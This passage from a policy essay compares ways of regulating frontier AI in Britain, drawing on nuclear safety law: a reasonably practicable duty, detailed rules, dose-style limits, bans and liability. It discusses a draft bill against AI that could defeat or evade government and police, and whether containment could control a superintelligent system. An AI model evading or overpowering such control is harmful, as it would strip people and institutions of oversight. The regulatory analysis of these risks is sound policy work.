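Making developers pay for harm can't solve the "winner's curse" either, because a developer that underestimates the danger of its model also underestimates what it might have to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues see this as a strong reason for regulation that makes every developer take certain precautions, whatever it believes about the risk.

The objection about assets is therefore right for the largest harms. It would also apply to a reasonably practicable duty if regulators enforced it only with fines, particularly British fines, which are small compared with a large developer's income. The duty's advantage is that inspectors can stop a release before it causes harm.

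### Detailed rules and fixed limits

Detailed rules are predictable and easy to check. They also limit inspectors' discretion, which the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce says helps to control costs. For example, an inspector bound by a specific rule about fuel pools could not have asked for a 230-metre ramp.

The weakness of detailed rules is that somebody has to foresee the danger and keep the rules up to date. Nuclear regulators in the United States and Brazil traditionally relied on detailed rules but are now moving towards setting goals, in the United States for advanced reactors. The taskforce also notes that no large nuclear state relies on one approach alone. For AI, detailed rules suit routine tasks such as the isolation check, but they would work badly as a complete list of dangerous capabilities.

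Fixed limits ask for a result and leave the method to the company, but the company or the regulator has to measure that result. Radiation shows what this takes. ONR wanted an objective for members of the public that matched a risk of death of 1 in a million a year. Its standard model assumes that each sievert of radiation adds 5% to a person's risk of death, so it divided one by the other:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

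Engineers can measure or calculate a dose, so an inspector can check compliance without estimating deaths. But the result depends on the conversion between dose and risk of death. The taskforce calls this dose objective far too strict, because it is less than a hundredth of the dose an average person in Britain normally receives, and the model used for the conversion is very uncertain at such low doses.

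AI has no equivalent of the 5% figure. An auditor can measure what percentage of harmful requests get past a filter, but no accepted formula converts that percentage into expected deaths.

### Activities that should not happen at all

On its own, a duty to take reasonable precautions can make a dangerous activity look acceptable merely because the company has been careful. Suppose a model earns £10 billion a year in profit, and the only way to reduce its remaining risk is to withdraw it. If a life is valued at £2.5 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer would have to withdraw the model only if withdrawal were expected to save more than 400 lives a year. If the profit doubled, the threshold would rise to 800.

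The cost test can't decide whether an activity is worth having, because under it the company's profit counts as a reason to continue. Stirling and Johnstone make a similar complaint about nuclear power. British nuclear law has a separate process, called Justification, for deciding whether a new type of reactor would bring enough benefit to society. Britain has no equivalent for frontier AI. The taskforce wants to abolish Justification for new light-water reactors, the most common kind, because it thinks other stages already cover the question.

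The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the UK Parliament by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it a crime to develop AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

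The argument for a ban is strongest where failure would be permanent. If a system overpowered the government, no inspector could serve a notice on its developer and no court could award damages. A ban also removes the need to agree on how likely failure is, and a company couldn't escape it by showing that every further safeguard was too expensive. HSE's framework already rules out activities that nobody could be confident of controlling.

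Developers may not know what a model can do until they have built it, so the bill covers "precursor skills", such as hacking or developing weapons without meaningful human direction. A company that set out to materially improve one of these skills would be breaking the law. If it did so unintentionally, a court would presume that its work had carried a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence.

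This would probably cover much current work. A developer in Britain whose models improved as much as OpenAI's did on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network would struggle to argue that the improvement was immaterial, even if it wanted the skill for defending networks.

Even this ban depends partly on reasonableness. If a company didn't intend to build superintelligence, its guilt would depend on recklessness. A court would ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have gone ahead. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, keep the burden in proportion to the risk and review their reasoning at least every six months. Failing to take a relevant precaution would normally be enough to prove recklessness. An auditor would therefore have detailed rules for the clear cases but would still have to judge what was reasonable in the others.

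The important difference between the bill and the British duty is that, under the bill, a court would ignore any additional precautions meant to manage a superintelligent system rather than prevent one. Under the duty, a developer could argue that strong containment made the system safe enough to build. An auditor can't settle whether such containment could work. People who think it could should prefer the duty, at least for research, while those who think it couldn't will want the ban.

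### Combining the approaches

Radiation law already combines a fixed dose limit with a duty to reduce doses below that limit so far as is reasonably practicable. The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year, which on ONR's model means a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. An operator can't justify exceeding it by arguing that compliance is expensive.

The same structure would answer much of the objection that some activities should not happen, provided Parliament put the AI limit into law. For the most extreme systems, where risk estimates mean very little, the limit could be a ban on building anything that independent experts don't know how to control. This ban would be narrower than ControlAI's bill, because a developer would not breach it just by improving a model's hacking ability. It would also be harder to enforce, since experts disagree about control.

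The taskforce would add a lower boundary by having the government direct regulators to treat a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to. This could save time in nuclear power, where engineers can estimate many risks fairly well. In AI, it would give developers another reason to produce low estimates, which would make it harder for inspectors to ask about a cheap safeguard the developer had left out.

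Liability should remain alongside the duty because inspections and prosecutions are not designed to compensate victims. Section 47 of the 1974 Act prevents people from suing over a breach of its general duties, so an injured person normally has to rely on negligence. The records an AI duty would require could make such claims easier to prove.

Developers would probably ask for immunity in return for complying with the duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that immunity would reduce the incentive to do more than the regulator asks, and could freeze safety practices while people are still learning what works. By default, American courts treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. That is a sensible rule for AI too. A developer could use its safety case to defend itself, and the families could use the list of rejected safeguards to argue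 that it should have done more.
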